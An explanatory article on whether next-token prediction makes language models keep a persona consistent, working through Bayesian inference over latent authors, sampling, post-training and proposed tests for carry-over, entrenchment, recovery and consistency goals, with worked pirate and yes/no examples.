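# Whether next-token prediction creates a drive to keep a persona consistent

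## Next-token prediction, personas and four meanings of a drive to be consistent

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next word is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models, and they tend to keep to a recognisable character. An assistant that opens a conversation politely is usually still polite twenty messages later, and a chatbot asked to talk like a pirate will generally keep doing so, at least for a while.

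One explanation of this steadiness relies only on the training task. To predict the next word of a text well, a model must infer what sort of person is writing, and when the same model generates text, it carries on as that person. On this account, nobody has to add consistency deliberately. People sometimes add a stronger claim, that a predictor would come to favour consistent text because it is easy to predict. Both claims are expressed by saying that models have a "drive" to stay in character. The word can mean at least four different things, and telling them apart requires some knowledge of how models learn and generate text.

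### How a base model learns and generates text

Language models work on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. English tokens are mostly whole words, while tokens in other languages are smaller pieces. In *Speech and Language Processing*, Jurafsky and Martin (2026) count 27 tokens in a German title of 12 words. Given the tokens so far, called the context, the model outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In the textbook's example, which keeps only four candidate words, the probabilities after "So long and thanks for" are 0.44 for "all", 0.33 for "the", 0.15 for "your" and 0.08 for "that".

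Developers first train the model on a very large body of existing text, chiefly web pages. At each position the training program compares the model's probabilities with the token that actually comes next. The measure of error is the cross-entropy loss, which for a single position reduces to

loss = −log P(actual next token | context)

The loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the actual next word is "all", and about 2.53 if it is "that". The program averages such losses over many positions, adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the average, and repeats this over a very large number of tokens (more than 15 trillion for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B). The result is a base model, a language model trained only to predict the next token of existing text.

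This loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match how often each continuation occurs in real text. Suppose that after a certain opening, 70% of real texts continue in pirate talk and 30% in plain English. A model that gives pirate talk probability p has an average loss of −0.7 ln p − 0.3 ln(1 − p). This is lowest, at about 0.61, when p = 0.7. With p = 0.99, the loss rises to about 1.39. So the training task rewards matching the rate at which real writers stick to a character, rather than sticking to one character as such.

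During this training, the context is always the real text. Even when the model gives most of its probability to a wrong word, it receives the true word as context for the next prediction. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* calls this teacher forcing. The model's prediction at one position therefore never changes the text it has to predict at the next.

To generate text, a program draws one token at random according to the model's probabilities, appends it to the context, and runs the model again on the longer context. If the token drawn after "So long and thanks for" is "all", the model then assigns a probability of 0.77 to "the" and 0.17 to "your". The loop continues until the program draws a token that marks the end. Jurafsky and Martin point out that the model therefore conditions on its own earlier output as well as on the prompt. A token drawn by chance early in a reply thus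 becomes part of the evidence about who is writing.

The sampling temperature controls how random each draw is. The program divides the model's raw scores by the temperature before turning them into probabilities, so a low temperature exaggerates the differences between tokens and a high one flattens them. In the four-word example, "all" has probability 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5 and 0.95 at 0.1, and at temperature 10 the four words are nearly equal. At temperature 0 the program always takes the most likely token. *Large Language Models* notes that text produced this way is generic and often repetitive, so when a model keeps reusing its own phrases, a low temperature may be the cause.

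### What post-training changes

A base model continues text, and a continuation is often not an answer. Jurafsky and Martin give an example from early work on GPT models. The prompt asked for an explanation of the moon landing for a six-year-old, and the model produced another request, to explain the theory of gravity to a six-year-old. This output is a sensible guess at the next line in a list of exercises.

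Post-training turns a base model into an assistant. It usually includes instruction tuning, in which developers train the model on instructions paired with good responses. This stage still uses next-token prediction and the same loss, but only the response tokens count. In preference alignment, people or other models compare two responses to a prompt, and training raises the probability of the better one. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics exercises, and training reinforces successful attempts. These last two stages train the model to produce responses that score well as a whole, rather than to predict text that somebody wrote. When a chat model keeps to its character, the cause may therefore be prediction, reward, or both. Base models give cleaner evidence about prediction alone, but most experiments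 on long conversations use chat models because people converse with those.

A chat model receives its input as a transcript with markers that show who is speaking. The transcript usually begins with a system prompt, in which the operator of the service sets the task, tone or role. The model's weights do not change during the conversation, but the model can still pick up a task or style from examples in its context. Researchers call this in-context learning. What the model learns this way is lost when the conversation ends.

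### Personas and the idea of a simulator

A persona is a character or author, with traits and a way of writing, whose text the model produces. The pirate is one persona, and the Assistant, with a capital letter, is the default persona that post-training gives a chat model. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for its models' behaviour, describes conversations in which the model plays a single participant, the assistant. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) distinguishes the Assistant, which it compares to a character in a story, from the network that generates the character's lines. Its title refers to the view that post-training mainly selects and refines such a character. A model can produce a rough Assistant without post-training. The essay describes an early method that placed fourteen sample conversations with a helpful assistant before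 the user's question and let the model continue the pattern.

Usage of "persona" varies somewhat. The online essay *On the functional self of LLMs* uses the word only for a role that a model can take on or put down. It asks whether post-training also creates a deeper, more persistent character distinct from the Assistant, but leaves the question open. It is more definite about base models, arguing that a base model has no reason to identify with any one writer because it predicts every writer in its training text.

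The idea that a language model produces characters without being one of them developed in 2022 and 2023. Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, illustrated it with a toy encyclopedia written by equal numbers of three types of author. A-type authors believed one set of propositions, B-type authors believed a different set, and O-type authors believed everything in both sets, including the contradictions. Each article had a single author, whose type was not labeled. Andreas generated 10,000 articles of ten propositions each and trained a small neural network to predict them.

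When Andreas then sampled new articles from the network, 31% were consistent with an A-type author, 33% with a B-type author, and the remaining 36% with only an O-type. These proportions are close to those in the encyclopedia. A simple classifier given the network's internal state at the fifth token of an article identified the type of author 98% of the time. The state also affected the output. When Andreas set the network's starting state to the average for A-type articles, it generated A-type propositions 89% of the time. So the network had learned to keep to one author within an article, although its articles contradicted one another.

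Real models of that period were less consistent. Andreas quotes a sample from a GPT-3 model in which a narrator says she had never eaten grilled cheese before her mother died, then recalls two sentences later that her mother always made it for her in childhood. The idea is easier to demonstrate in a toy world with three kinds of author than in ordinary text, which has far more kinds of author and far subtler differences between them.

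In the same year, the pseudonymous writer janus proposed calling the model a simulator and the characters it produces simulacra. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, adopted both terms and gave the idea its best-known academic form. Their simpler picture of a chatbot is an actor playing a part. They think a better one is an improviser who has not settled on a part and whose performance gradually narrows the possibilities. At any moment, the model maintains what they call a superposition, a probability distribution over all the characters that could have produced the text so far.

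Shanahan and colleagues illustrate this with the game of twenty questions. A user asks a chatbot to think of an object without naming it, asks yes-or-no questions, gives up, and asks what the object was. The chatbot names something that fits all its answers. If the user then regenerates that last reply, the chatbot will sometimes name a different object that fits equally well. A player who had chosen an object at the start could not do this. The chatbot has only its earlier answers to stay consistent with, because it made no hidden choice (unless, as Shanahan and colleagues add, the model writes one down somewhere). The role also depends on the text so far, so the character changes when the conversation extends or overwrites the short description in the opening prompt.

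### Bayes' rule and a pirate who slips

The notion of narrowing a distribution over authors has a standard mathematical form. Call the unobserved source of a text its latent author. Bayes' rule gives the probability that each candidate deserves once the text is in view:

P(author | text) = P(text | author) × P(author) / P(text)

The probability that a particular author wrote the text (the posterior) is found by multiplying how plausible that author was beforehand (the prior) by how likely that author was to write this text, then dividing by P(text) so that the probabilities of all the candidates add up to one. An ideal predictor would then forecast the next words by averaging the predictions for each candidate, weighted by the posterior. Training on prediction may or may not produce something like this.

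A model whose system prompt tells it to be a pirate answers several questions in pirate talk and then one in plain English. Suppose, for illustration, that just before this slip the text supports two candidates for the character: a committed pirate, with probability 0.9, who lapses into plain English in 2% of replies, and a half-hearted pirate, with probability 0.1, who lapses in 50%. At that point, the chance that the next reply will be in pirate talk is about 93%.

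The half-hearted pirate is 25 times more likely to slip than the committed one. By Bayes' rule, one slip lowers the probability of the committed pirate from 0.9 to about 0.26, and the chance of pirate talk in the next reply falls to about 63%. That is the prediction one slip warrants, given these two candidates and these priors. The different meanings of "a drive to be consistent" correspond to different ways of matching or departing from this prediction.

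### Four meanings and how to test for them

*Carry-over*: the persona shown so far shapes what follows, as far as the evidence in the text warrants.

Carry-over predicts only the fall from 93% to 63%. To look for this fall, a tester can prepare two copies of the conversation that differ only in whether the last reply is in pirate talk or plain English, and then sample many next replies from each. OpenAI states that developers may submit "assistant" messages that the assistant never generated, so the tester can write the slip in by hand. This is better than waiting for a slip, because spontaneous slips are most likely in conversations where something already favours plain English, and that same influence, rather than the first slip, might cause a second plain reply. At temperature 0, the tester would probably miss the effect, because the model would answer in pirate talk every time whether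 it gave pirate talk a probability of 63% or 93%.

If there is carry-over, the size of the shift should depend on how much evidence a slip gives about the persona. A second unexplained slip should lower the share of pirate talk further, to about 51% in the example. A slip with an innocent explanation should change it very little. For example, the user might have asked for that one answer in plain English, for a relative who finds pirate talk hard to follow. A committed pirate would have complied as readily as a half-hearted one, so the probability of pirate talk in the next reply should stay close to its original value. If the two copies of the conversation led to the same replies, or if the explanation made no difference, that would be evidence against carry-over.

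*Entrenchment*: the model sticks to what it has already said more than the evidence warrants.

Suppose that after the single slip only 20% of the next replies are in pirate talk. No mixture of the two candidates can produce this, because even the half-hearted pirate uses pirate talk half the time. This looks like entrenchment. After answering once in plain English, the model keeps doing so more often than the slip justifies. Entrenchment can also preserve the pirate persona, if a model keeps up the accent after the text makes clear that the game is over.

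The shift that a slip warrants depends on which candidate writers the tester includes. If we add a third candidate, a writer who stops playing the pirate at this reply and never resumes, and give it a prior of 0.05 taken from the committed pirate, the warranted share of pirate talk after the slip falls from 63% to about 36%. A defender of the Bayesian account could keep adding candidates until the posterior matched whatever the model did, and the account would then predict nothing. One remedy is to use artificial text from known sources, as Andreas did, so that the tester can calculate the correct posterior in advance. Another is to collect real role-play by human writers and count how often those who slip return to the persona, which for a base model is close to the standard that training applies. The case where the user's request fully explains the slip also helps, because the third candidate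 can't then account for a shift towards plain English in later replies. Replies that match the calculated posterior, or move less than it does, would be evidence against entrenchment.

*Recovery*: the model returns to its persona after text that contradicts it.

Recovery means that over several replies, with no reminder from the user, the share of pirate talk rises back to its level in the copy of the conversation that never had a slip. If the share stays low or falls further with each reply, there is no recovery.

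Some recovery follows from carry-over alone. In the example with two candidates, if the model happens to produce five pirate replies after its slip, those replies are enough evidence to raise the probability of the committed pirate back to about 0.91, slightly above where it started. So a return to character does not prove that a separate mechanism restores it. To find one, a tester would have to vary the amount of pirate talk before the slip. Recovery by inference should be weaker when there is little earlier text to outweigh the slip. If recovery is just as strong after one pirate reply as after thirty, that would suggest something else maintains the persona, perhaps the system prompt or the model's weights.

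It also matters which persona the model returns to. A chat model's default Assistant persona ordinarily speaks plain English, so a model that seems to have failed to recover the pirate may have returned to the Assistant. Measuring only the distance from the starting point cannot distinguish these cases. In *SPASM* (2026), a method for simulating conversations, the model answers the same probe questions before and during a conversation. The answers are converted into numerical vectors that represent their meaning, and the distance between earlier and later answers measures persona drift, the gradual departure from a persona, but not its direction. In *Persistent Personas?*, Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues (2025) gave personality questionnaires to models playing fictional characters, then compared the results with both the character's known traits and the same model's results without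 a persona. Over long dialogues, the answers moved away from the character and towards those of the model with no persona. This suggests that a tester in the pirate example should include a third conversation, with no pirate in it, as a reference point.

*Consistency goal*: the model chooses outputs because they will make later text more consistent or predictable.

Carry-over, entrenchment and recovery all describe how earlier text affects later text. A consistency goal would make the model's present choice depend on its expected effects on later text. For example, the pirate might either begin a rambling story, which is likely given the text so far but could go anywhere, or say a stock "Arr, matey", which is less likely but makes the following replies easy to predict. A model with a consistency goal would choose the stock phrase more often than the text so far justifies, and this excess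 would be larger when many replies remain than when the conversation is about to end. If the model's choices match the probabilities that human writing would support at that point, and the length of the remaining conversation has no further effect, that is evidence against such a goal.

Ordinary repetition is weak evidence of a goal, because a low temperature produces repetition without one. A return to pirate talk after the slip is also weak evidence, because a model with the goal of producing predictable text might do just as well by answering in plain English from then on.

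A drive to be consistent could also belong to either the character or the network. The pirate might take pride in his accent and apologise for the lapse, and a good predictor would write that apology because such a pirate would make it. Shanahan and colleagues allow simulacra to have goals in this sense but deny that the simulator has any of its own. Marks and colleagues treat it as an open question, at least for post-trained models, whether some source of agency exists outside the Assistant. Only a goal of the network's own would support the claim that prediction makes a model seek consistency, so an apologetic pirate, or an Assistant that says it likes being consistent, is not evidence either way.

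### Agreement between conversations and obedience to a system prompt

Two other kinds of consistency are easy to confuse with these four. One is factual agreement between separate conversations. If the pirate's ship is the Black Gull on Monday and the Salty Widow on Tuesday, carry-over hasn't failed, because Tuesday's context contains nothing from Monday. The toy encyclopedia shows the same pattern, with coherent articles that contradict each other. Andreas concludes that a model trained on writers with incompatible beliefs need not, as a whole, hold any belief about a given proposition. If a chat model gives the same account of itself in every conversation, the cause must be something the conversations share, namely the weights and perhaps a system prompt. A test for any of the four meanings therefore has to take place within a single conversation.

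The other explanation is obedience. The pirate's system prompt is an instruction, and a model may return to pirate talk simply because it follows instructions. OpenAI ranks the sources of instructions by authority, with the company's own fixed rules first, followed by system messages, developers, users and default guidelines. The assistant's own earlier messages have no authority. A model that followed this ranking perfectly would return to pirate talk after one slip or ten, because its plain-English replies can't override the developer's instruction. After ten slips, a Bayesian reader of the same transcript would seriously doubt the pirate persona. In principle, then, varying the number of slips could distinguish the two explanations.

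In practice they mix, partly because a system prompt's influence may weaken. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) reports that drift from instructions coincides with declining attention to the system prompt, where attention is the mechanism by which a model weights earlier tokens. The paper offers a causal link only as a hypothesis. If a pirate persona fades over a long conversation, the cause might therefore be the instruction's weakening influence, accumulating contrary evidence, or both.

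A tester can remove the instruction by establishing the pirate through a few pages of sample dialogue, with no order to imitate it, and then inserting the slip. Another way is to study the Assistant, which needs no system prompt. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) did this with simulated users and found that the models stayed within the Assistant's range in conversations about coding and writing but drifted away from it in conversations about therapy and philosophy. The models had no assigned role to disobey. A tester can also have the user tell the pirate to stop, then count how many replies it takes for the pirate talk to end. An obedient model stops at once, so any pirate talk after the order comes from the text earlier in the conversation or from the model's weights.

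## Why predicting text means inferring its author

The argument that prediction alone makes a model keep to a persona has five premises:

1. A model's average training loss is lowest when its probabilities equal the true probabilities of each next token given the text so far.
2. The source of a document, such as its writer, mostly stays the same from beginning to end.
3. The best prediction is therefore an average of what each possible author would write next, weighted by the posterior.
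4. Trained networks come close to this best prediction.
5. A model treats its own output like any other text.

If all five premises hold, a model that has generated a page of pirate talk will infer that the author is a pirate and keep writing as one. Premises 1 to 3 are mostly mathematics, apart from the factual claim that a document's source stays the same throughout. Experiments are needed to determine whether real networks satisfy premises 4 and 5.

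### What the training loss rewards

For any given context, the average loss splits into two parts:

average loss = H(true) + KL(true ‖ model)

The first term is the entropy of the true distribution. It measures how unpredictable the text is, and no model can reduce it. The second term, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, measures how far the model's probabilities are from the true ones. It is never negative, and it is zero only when the two match. *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) applies this to whole documents. The loss on a document is a sum over positions, so a model with the lowest possible loss must match the true probabilities at every position, given everything that came before.

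This result is secure but limited in scope, because the true probabilities are those of the training corpus, and a corpus is a selection of text. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted web pages into 24 formats, such as news articles and tutorials, and found that filters meant to pick out high-quality pages also change the mix of formats. Filtering a corpus therefore changes the prior, which is the probability the model gives each possible author before it has any text to go on. The loss also does not constrain predictions for contexts that never occur in training, and many prompts are such contexts.

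### The average over authors

Suppose a model has read some text by an unknown author. The probability that a particular candidate wrote it and that a particular token comes next is a product:

p(next, author | text) = p(next | author, text) × p(author | text)

Exactly one of the candidates wrote the text, so adding up this product over all of them gives the probability of the next token:

p(next | text) = Σ p(next | author, text) × p(author | text), summed over authors

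Statisticians call this the posterior predictive distribution. The first factor is the probability that a given author would write the next token, and the second is the posterior probability of that author, which comes from Bayes' rule. Since the loss is lowest at the true probabilities, a model that minimizes it must output this average.

The derivation uses only the rules of probability, so the formula would hold even if each sentence in a document had a different author. When one author writes the whole document, every earlier sentence is evidence about who writes the next one. The formula describes only outputs, so a network could produce the right probabilities without representing authors internally in any recognisable way.

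A small example with two authors who answer yes-or-no questions shows how much consistency the formula produces. Author A answers Yes 80% of the time, author B answers Yes 20% of the time, and A wrote 60% of the documents. A is four times as likely as B to answer Yes, so each Yes multiplies the odds that A is the author by four. Each No divides those odds by four.

| Answers so far | Probability that A is the author | Probability that the next answer is Yes |
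|---|---|---|
| none | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| Yes | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| Yes, Yes | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Yes, Yes, Yes | 0.99 | 0.79 |
| Yes, Yes, Yes, No | 0.96 | 0.78 |

After three Yes answers the author is almost certainly A, but the next answer will still be No about one time in five, because A says No that often. The probability of another Yes never passes 0.80, however long the run becomes. A model that gave Yes a probability of 0.99, as if certainty about the author were certainty about the answer, would have an average loss of 0.96 on the next answer, compared with 0.51 for the correct prediction. If the correct predictor generated ten more answers, all ten would be Yes only about 11% of the time, because inferring the author makes the text only as consistent as the author is.

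The last row of the table shows that one contradictory answer changes the prediction only slightly, even when it follows just three answers that point the other way.

Feder and Urbanke (2026), in *Learning Source Structure*, trained a small transformer, the type of network used in today's language models, on nearly the same problem. Each training sequence came from a coin that landed on heads either 20% or 80% of the time, with both biases equally likely. They trained a second transformer on coins of every possible bias and tested both on the 20% and 80% coins. Over 256 predictions, the first transformer's total loss was 2.293 bits lower than the second's. The exact Bayesian calculation gives a difference of 2.290 bits. Feder and Urbanke caution that agreement in loss does not establish that a network computes a posterior.

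The ceiling of 0.80 depends on which authors exist. Suppose a third author, C, always answers Yes and wrote 10% of the documents, with A's share reduced by the same amount. The probability of another Yes is then 0.85 after three Yes answers and 0.93 after ten, and it keeps rising. The web contains similarly repetitive text, such as price lists, templates and song refrains. A predictor can therefore be right to grow more confident, each time a phrase repeats, that it will appear again, so growing repetition alone does not demonstrate entrenchment.

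### Why differences between documents force a model to adapt

If every document recorded flips of the same coin, a model could learn the coin's bias during training, and the earlier flips in a document would not help it predict the next one. Riechers and colleagues argue that adapting to context becomes unavoidable when documents come from different sources. They call such data non-ergodic, meaning that the statistics within a typical document differ from those of the whole corpus. Web text is clearly non-ergodic. For example, the word after "Mr." is often "Dursley" in a Harry Potter book and "Wonka" in *Charlie and the Chocolate Factory*.

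They built a toy version of this case in which half the training sequences mixed filler words with "Mr. Dursley" and the other half mixed them with "Mr. Wonka". The trained model split its probability between the two names until one had appeared, and from then on it confidently predicted that name. The loss dropped suddenly during training when the model gained this ability. Other researchers had linked such drops to induction heads, which are parts of a transformer that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. Copying the earlier name and inferring the kind of document give the same prediction here because each document contains only one of the names. With an author like A, who says Yes only 80% of the time, pure copying would predict too much repetition.

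In another experiment, Riechers and colleagues trained transformers on sequences of flips from many coins with different biases, using one coin per sequence. When they tested a model on a fair coin, its loss first rose above its starting level, because the first few flips of a fair coin look like evidence of a biased one, and then fell. They also derived how quickly the extra loss from not knowing the coin should shrink. With a very large number of coins, this extra loss averages about 1/(2ℓ) after ℓ flips, so doubling the number of flips halves it. With only a few distinct coins, it falls exponentially and soon becomes negligible.

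How quickly a predictor adapts also depends on how the sources differ. A word that only one source uses identifies that source at once, while sources that use the same words at slightly different rates take a long time to tell apart. Riechers and colleagues describe a hierarchy of language, genre, author and attitude, which a model narrows down as it reads. On this account, "Arr" identifies a pirate almost immediately, but working out exactly how gloomy the pirate is may take many pages. An ideal predictor would settle on the broad outline of a persona early and keep adjusting the details.

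### Latent concepts and unnatural prompts

The mathematics so far covers text that resembles the training documents, but prompts often do not resemble them. Given the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", GPT-3 completes "Marie Curie was" with "Polish", although few documents consist of such lists. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) tried to explain why such prompts work.

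In their model of training data, each document has a latent concept, which stands in for the author. A hidden Markov model generates the document by moving at random among hidden states and emitting a token at each step. The concept sets the probability of each move. A biography, for instance, tends to go from name to nationality to occupation. The corpus is a mixture of these hidden Markov models. The prompt about Einstein and Gandhi goes from name to nationality and then to another name, which is an unlikely move in a biography. The language model has to infer the concept despite such unlikely moves.

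Xie and colleagues proved that as the number of examples in the prompt grows, the model's most likely output becomes the best answer under the concept behind the prompt. The proof assumes that the model has learned the training distribution exactly and that the prompt's concept is one of those in the training data. The separator between examples, such as a line break, must not strongly favour one concept over another, and each example must start roughly as text after a separator normally would. The main condition is distinguishability. For every rival concept,

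Σ KL(prompt concept ‖ rival), summed over the k tokens of an example > ε(start) + ε(separator)

The left side is the evidence one example gives against the rival, and the right side bounds the error from the unnatural joins. Longer examples make the condition easier to meet.

The proof tracks the weight of each rival relative to the correct concept. After n examples, this weight is proportional to exp(n × r), where r is the average log-likelihood ratio per example. If r settles at a negative number, the rival's weight shrinks to zero and the correct concept dominates the average. Likewise, for the two authors above, twenty answers by A typically contain 16 Yes and 4 No, which divides the weight of B by 4¹², or about 17 million. For rivals too similar to satisfy the condition, Xie and colleagues showed under further assumptions that the remaining error shrinks as the examples get longer. Concepts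 that are hard to tell apart also make similar predictions, so confusing them adds little error.

The theorem supports carry-over because it shows how even an odd prompt can select a source. However, it concerns only the most likely output. In the two-author example, it would guarantee that the model ranks Yes first, but not that the model gives Yes a probability of 0.79.

To test the theory, Xie and colleagues created a synthetic dataset called GINC, with 1,000 documents from five concepts and about 10 million tokens. They trained transformers and LSTMs (an older type of network that reads text one token at a time) and gave them prompts with up to 64 examples. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the examples. It did not rise when the training data contained only one concept, when the tokens followed one another at random, or when the prompts came from concepts absent from the training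 data. At least in this small setting, the models could use context to identify a familiar source but not to learn a new one.

Some of the results fit the theory less well. With a vocabulary of 50 tokens and 64 examples of ten tokens each, a transformer with 12 layers answered 81% of prompts correctly and one with 16 layers 85%, although both had the same loss on held-out documents. An LSTM with a slightly higher loss reached 96%. Networks that predict ordinary documents about equally well can thus differ considerably on unusual prompts, because the training loss does not constrain their predictions on such prompts. Changing the order of the same four examples also changed accuracy by 10 to 40%. Order makes no difference in the two-author example but can matter in a hidden Markov model, and Xie and colleagues did not calculate how much it would affect an exact Bayesian predictor. In *Memory-Based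 Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions*, Genewein, Delétang and colleagues (2023) criticize the GINC experiments more generally for including no comparison with a predictor known to be optimal.

### Inferring beliefs and traits

A latent concept in GINC is just a table of transition probabilities, but the persona argument depends on models inferring more human properties, such as an author's beliefs. Andreas's toy encyclopedia is a simple case, and a rough calculation suggests that the classifier's 98% accuracy after five tokens is about the best possible. If each token is one proposition, and the A and B belief sets are equally large and do not overlap, an O-type author, who believes everything, has a 1 in 16 chance of opening with five propositions from the same set. Such an opening is indistinguishable from one by an A-type or B-type author. O-type authors write a third of the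 articles, so even an ideal classifier would misjudge about 2% of all articles.

Product reviews are a natural counterpart to the encyclopedia, because reviewers disagree with one another but are usually consistent within a review. Andreas describes a 2017 experiment in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on the text of 82 million Amazon reviews, without the star ratings. A single neuron came to track the reviewer's attitude, and it predicted with 92% accuracy whether a review was positive or negative. When the researchers held that neuron at one extreme or the other, the network generated favourable or unfavourable reviews, so the inferred attitude influenced what the network wrote.

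Later work extends this to many other traits. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) says it is well established that language models infer authors' attributes from text. The paper itself studies how six frontier models misjudge an author's age, so these inferences can be common but unreliable.

*Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (Joshi, Rando and colleagues, 2023) examines whether models also infer groups of authors. No single writer is right about everything, but writers who are truthful about medicine may resemble those who are truthful about law, for instance by writing formally. If so, a model could learn a "truthful persona" that covers all of them and predict that a writer who is accurate on one topic will be accurate on another.

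Their cleanest test used invented arithmetic. Each operator had a true meaning and a false one, and each equation began with a token naming the agent who wrote it. Four agents appeared in training with only three of the four operators, and the model was tested on predicting their answers for the fourth. In one version of the data, two of the other three agents were truthful on every operator and the third was untruthful on every operator. The model then predicted that an agent who had been truthful on three operators would also be truthful on the fourth. In the other version, each of those three agents was truthful on only two operators, with little overlap in which two. The model then predicted false answers on the fourth operator for the most truthful of the test agents, because the most similar agent in training had a false belief about it. This evidence suggests that traits carry over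 together only if they occurred together in the writers of the training data.

Joshi and colleagues also took Alpaca, an existing chat model, and trained it further on truthful answers from TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. They then asked it factually unrelated questions from the same set. The share of truthful answers rose from 39% to 74%. Training on untruthful answers lowered it to 10%, and training on ordinary trivia did not raise it. On a different set of misconceptions, truthful training raised the share only from 54% to 59%, well within the margin of error, although untruthful training still lowered it to 31%.

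These results suggest that truthfulness is partly one trait in the model rather than a set of separate facts. They are weaker evidence about inference from context, because further training changes the weights, whereas carry-over has to happen with the weights fixed. Alpaca had also already been through instruction tuning. The arithmetic model did not need to infer who was writing because a token identified the writer, a limitation Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. They also note that "no" is often the right answer in TruthfulQA, so the model may have learned a shortcut. There is more direct evidence for carry-over: twenty truthful examples in the prompt also made Alpaca substantially more truthful on the remaining questions, though ten did not.

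### Text whose author changes

The obvious objection to the argument is that much text does not have one constant author. *DoTA-RAG* (2025), a paper about a document retrieval system, applied a classifier built by Wettig and colleagues to a sample of 15 million web documents and labeled 17.4% as news articles, 15.6% as personal blogs and 14.9% as product pages. Most blog posts have one writer, but news articles quote people who disagree with each other. The classifier's 24 formats also include discussion forums and question-and-answer forums, where several people write on one page. In fiction, characters interrupt one another, lie, and change their minds.

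Part of the objection is easy to answer, because the source of a text can be a pair or group that takes turns. A good predictor can keep track of each member with little difficulty when the text makes clear whose turn it is. *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models* (2024) studied a model that predicts the next character in records of chess games, where two players take turns. A simple classifier could distinguish weak from strong players of the white pieces much better from this model's internal state than from an untrained network's.

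A defender of the fixed source could treat the novelist, or the forum as a whole, as the author. The formula would still hold, but the persona would no longer be the part that stays fixed. A novelist may write in the same style for 400 pages while a timid character becomes brave. A model that has correctly inferred the novelist should produce characters who change about as often as characters in novels do.

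Text can also be modelled without a fixed source. *Generalization Bounds for Transformer-Based Next-Token Prediction in a Language Model* (2026) distinguishes two ways to model a document. One gives each document a latent context that sets its word probabilities. The other lets certain words, such as "bar" in the description of a scene, remain relevant to predictions much later. The paper adopts the first as a modelling choice rather than a finding about text.

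The earlier example with two authors shows how much the possibility of a change in author matters. Suppose the other author has a 10% chance of taking over before each new answer, with nothing in the text to mark the change.

| Answers so far | Next answer is Yes, if the author never changes | Next answer is Yes, if the author may change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 Yes | 0.79 | 0.72 |
| 20 Yes | 0.80 | 0.72 |
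| 20 Yes, then 3 No | 0.80 | 0.31 |

Each column gives the ideal predictions for a different kind of corpus. If the author never changes, three No answers are just an unlikely run, but if authors can change partway through, they are good evidence that someone else is now writing. Correct inference can therefore produce either a persona that withstands three contradictory replies or one that collapses after them, depending on how often sources change in the training text.

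Neural networks can learn to expect such changes. Genewein and colleagues trained several types of network on sequences of zeros and ones whose bias switched at unmarked points. The best networks predicted nearly as well as the optimal Bayesian algorithm for each pattern of switching, even though that algorithm has to weigh many possible switching points at once. The networks had also learned the pattern they were trained on, and their predictions were not guaranteed to be optimal on sequences that switched in a different pattern.

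*In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) trained transformers on sequences of 30 numerical examples in which the rule linking inputs to outputs changed once, between the 10th and the 20th. Even before the change, models that did not know exactly when it would come were less accurate than a model that did, because their predictions already allowed for the possibility that the rule had changed. The drop from 0.79 to 0.72 in the first row of the table has the same cause.

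Feder and Urbanke studied the opposite case. They trained transformers only on sources that never changed, then replaced the source after 256 tokens without any signal. The models kept averaging the old evidence with the new. At token 1,024, which was 768 tokens after the change, their extra loss was still 0.350 bits per token, compared with 0.345 for an exact Bayesian predictor that assumes a permanent source. The training data justified this behavior, though it looks like stubbornness to an observer.

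Irony and deceit raise a different problem, because the author stays the same while the text misleads. Suppose that 5% of courteous letter writers are swindlers, who write like honest people except that each letter has a 10% chance of exposing them. After ten courteous letters, the probability that the writer is a swindler has fallen only to about 2%, because most of a swindler's letters look honest. A single revealing letter, which no honest writer would send, raises it to 100%, and later courteous letters cannot lower it. In a corpus with such characters, a good predictor would sometimes drop a long-established persona after one sentence and never return to it.

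## What happens when a model reads its own output

The calculations so far concern a model reading someone else's text. During generation, a model also reads tokens sampled from its own predictions, and premise 5 is that it treats them like any other text. For a base model, this is close to true by construction. Nothing in its context marks where each token came from, and because of teacher forcing, it never read its own output during training. The premise is not certain, since a network might still respond differently to text in its own style. The example of the two authors who answer yes-or-no questions shows what follows if the premise holds.

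### How sampling settles on an author

Author A says Yes 80% of the time and author B 20%, and A wrote 60% of the documents, so an ideal predictor starts by giving Yes a probability of 0.56. Let a program draw the first answer accordingly and add it to the text. If it draws Yes, the probability that A is the author rises from 0.6 to 0.857. If it draws No, that probability falls to 0.273. The average of these results, weighted by how often each occurs, is

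0.56 × 0.857 + 0.44 × 0.273 = 0.60

So on average the draw changes nothing. This is an instance of a general rule, the martingale property: an ideal Bayesian's belief, averaged over what it expects to see next, equals its present belief. The rule follows from Bayes' rule in a few lines. After a further token x, the posterior probability of A is

p(A | text, x) = p(x | A, text) × p(A | text) / p(x | text)

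To average this over the possible tokens, multiply it by p(x | text), which is the chance of drawing x, and add up the results. The multiplication cancels the denominator, which leaves

average = p(A | text) × Σ p(x | A, text), summed over x = p(A | text)

because A's probabilities for the next token add up to one. The same reasoning applies at every later token, so the average over all possible continuations is still 0.6 after a thousand answers.

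Single runs look quite different from the average. After ten sampled answers, the belief in one author or the other is above 0.9 in about 97% of runs. The reason is that the probability of a whole sequence is the product of the step-by-step predictions, and for an ideal predictor this product equals

0.6 × p(sequence | A) + 0.4 × p(sequence | B)

Sampling one answer at a time therefore produces each text with the same probability as a procedure that first picks an author at random (A with probability 0.6) and then writes everything as that author. The actual program never picks an author. Its early answers happen to favour A or B, and the predictor conditions on them, which makes later answers more likely to favour the same author. In the long run, 60% of texts settle on A and 40% on B.

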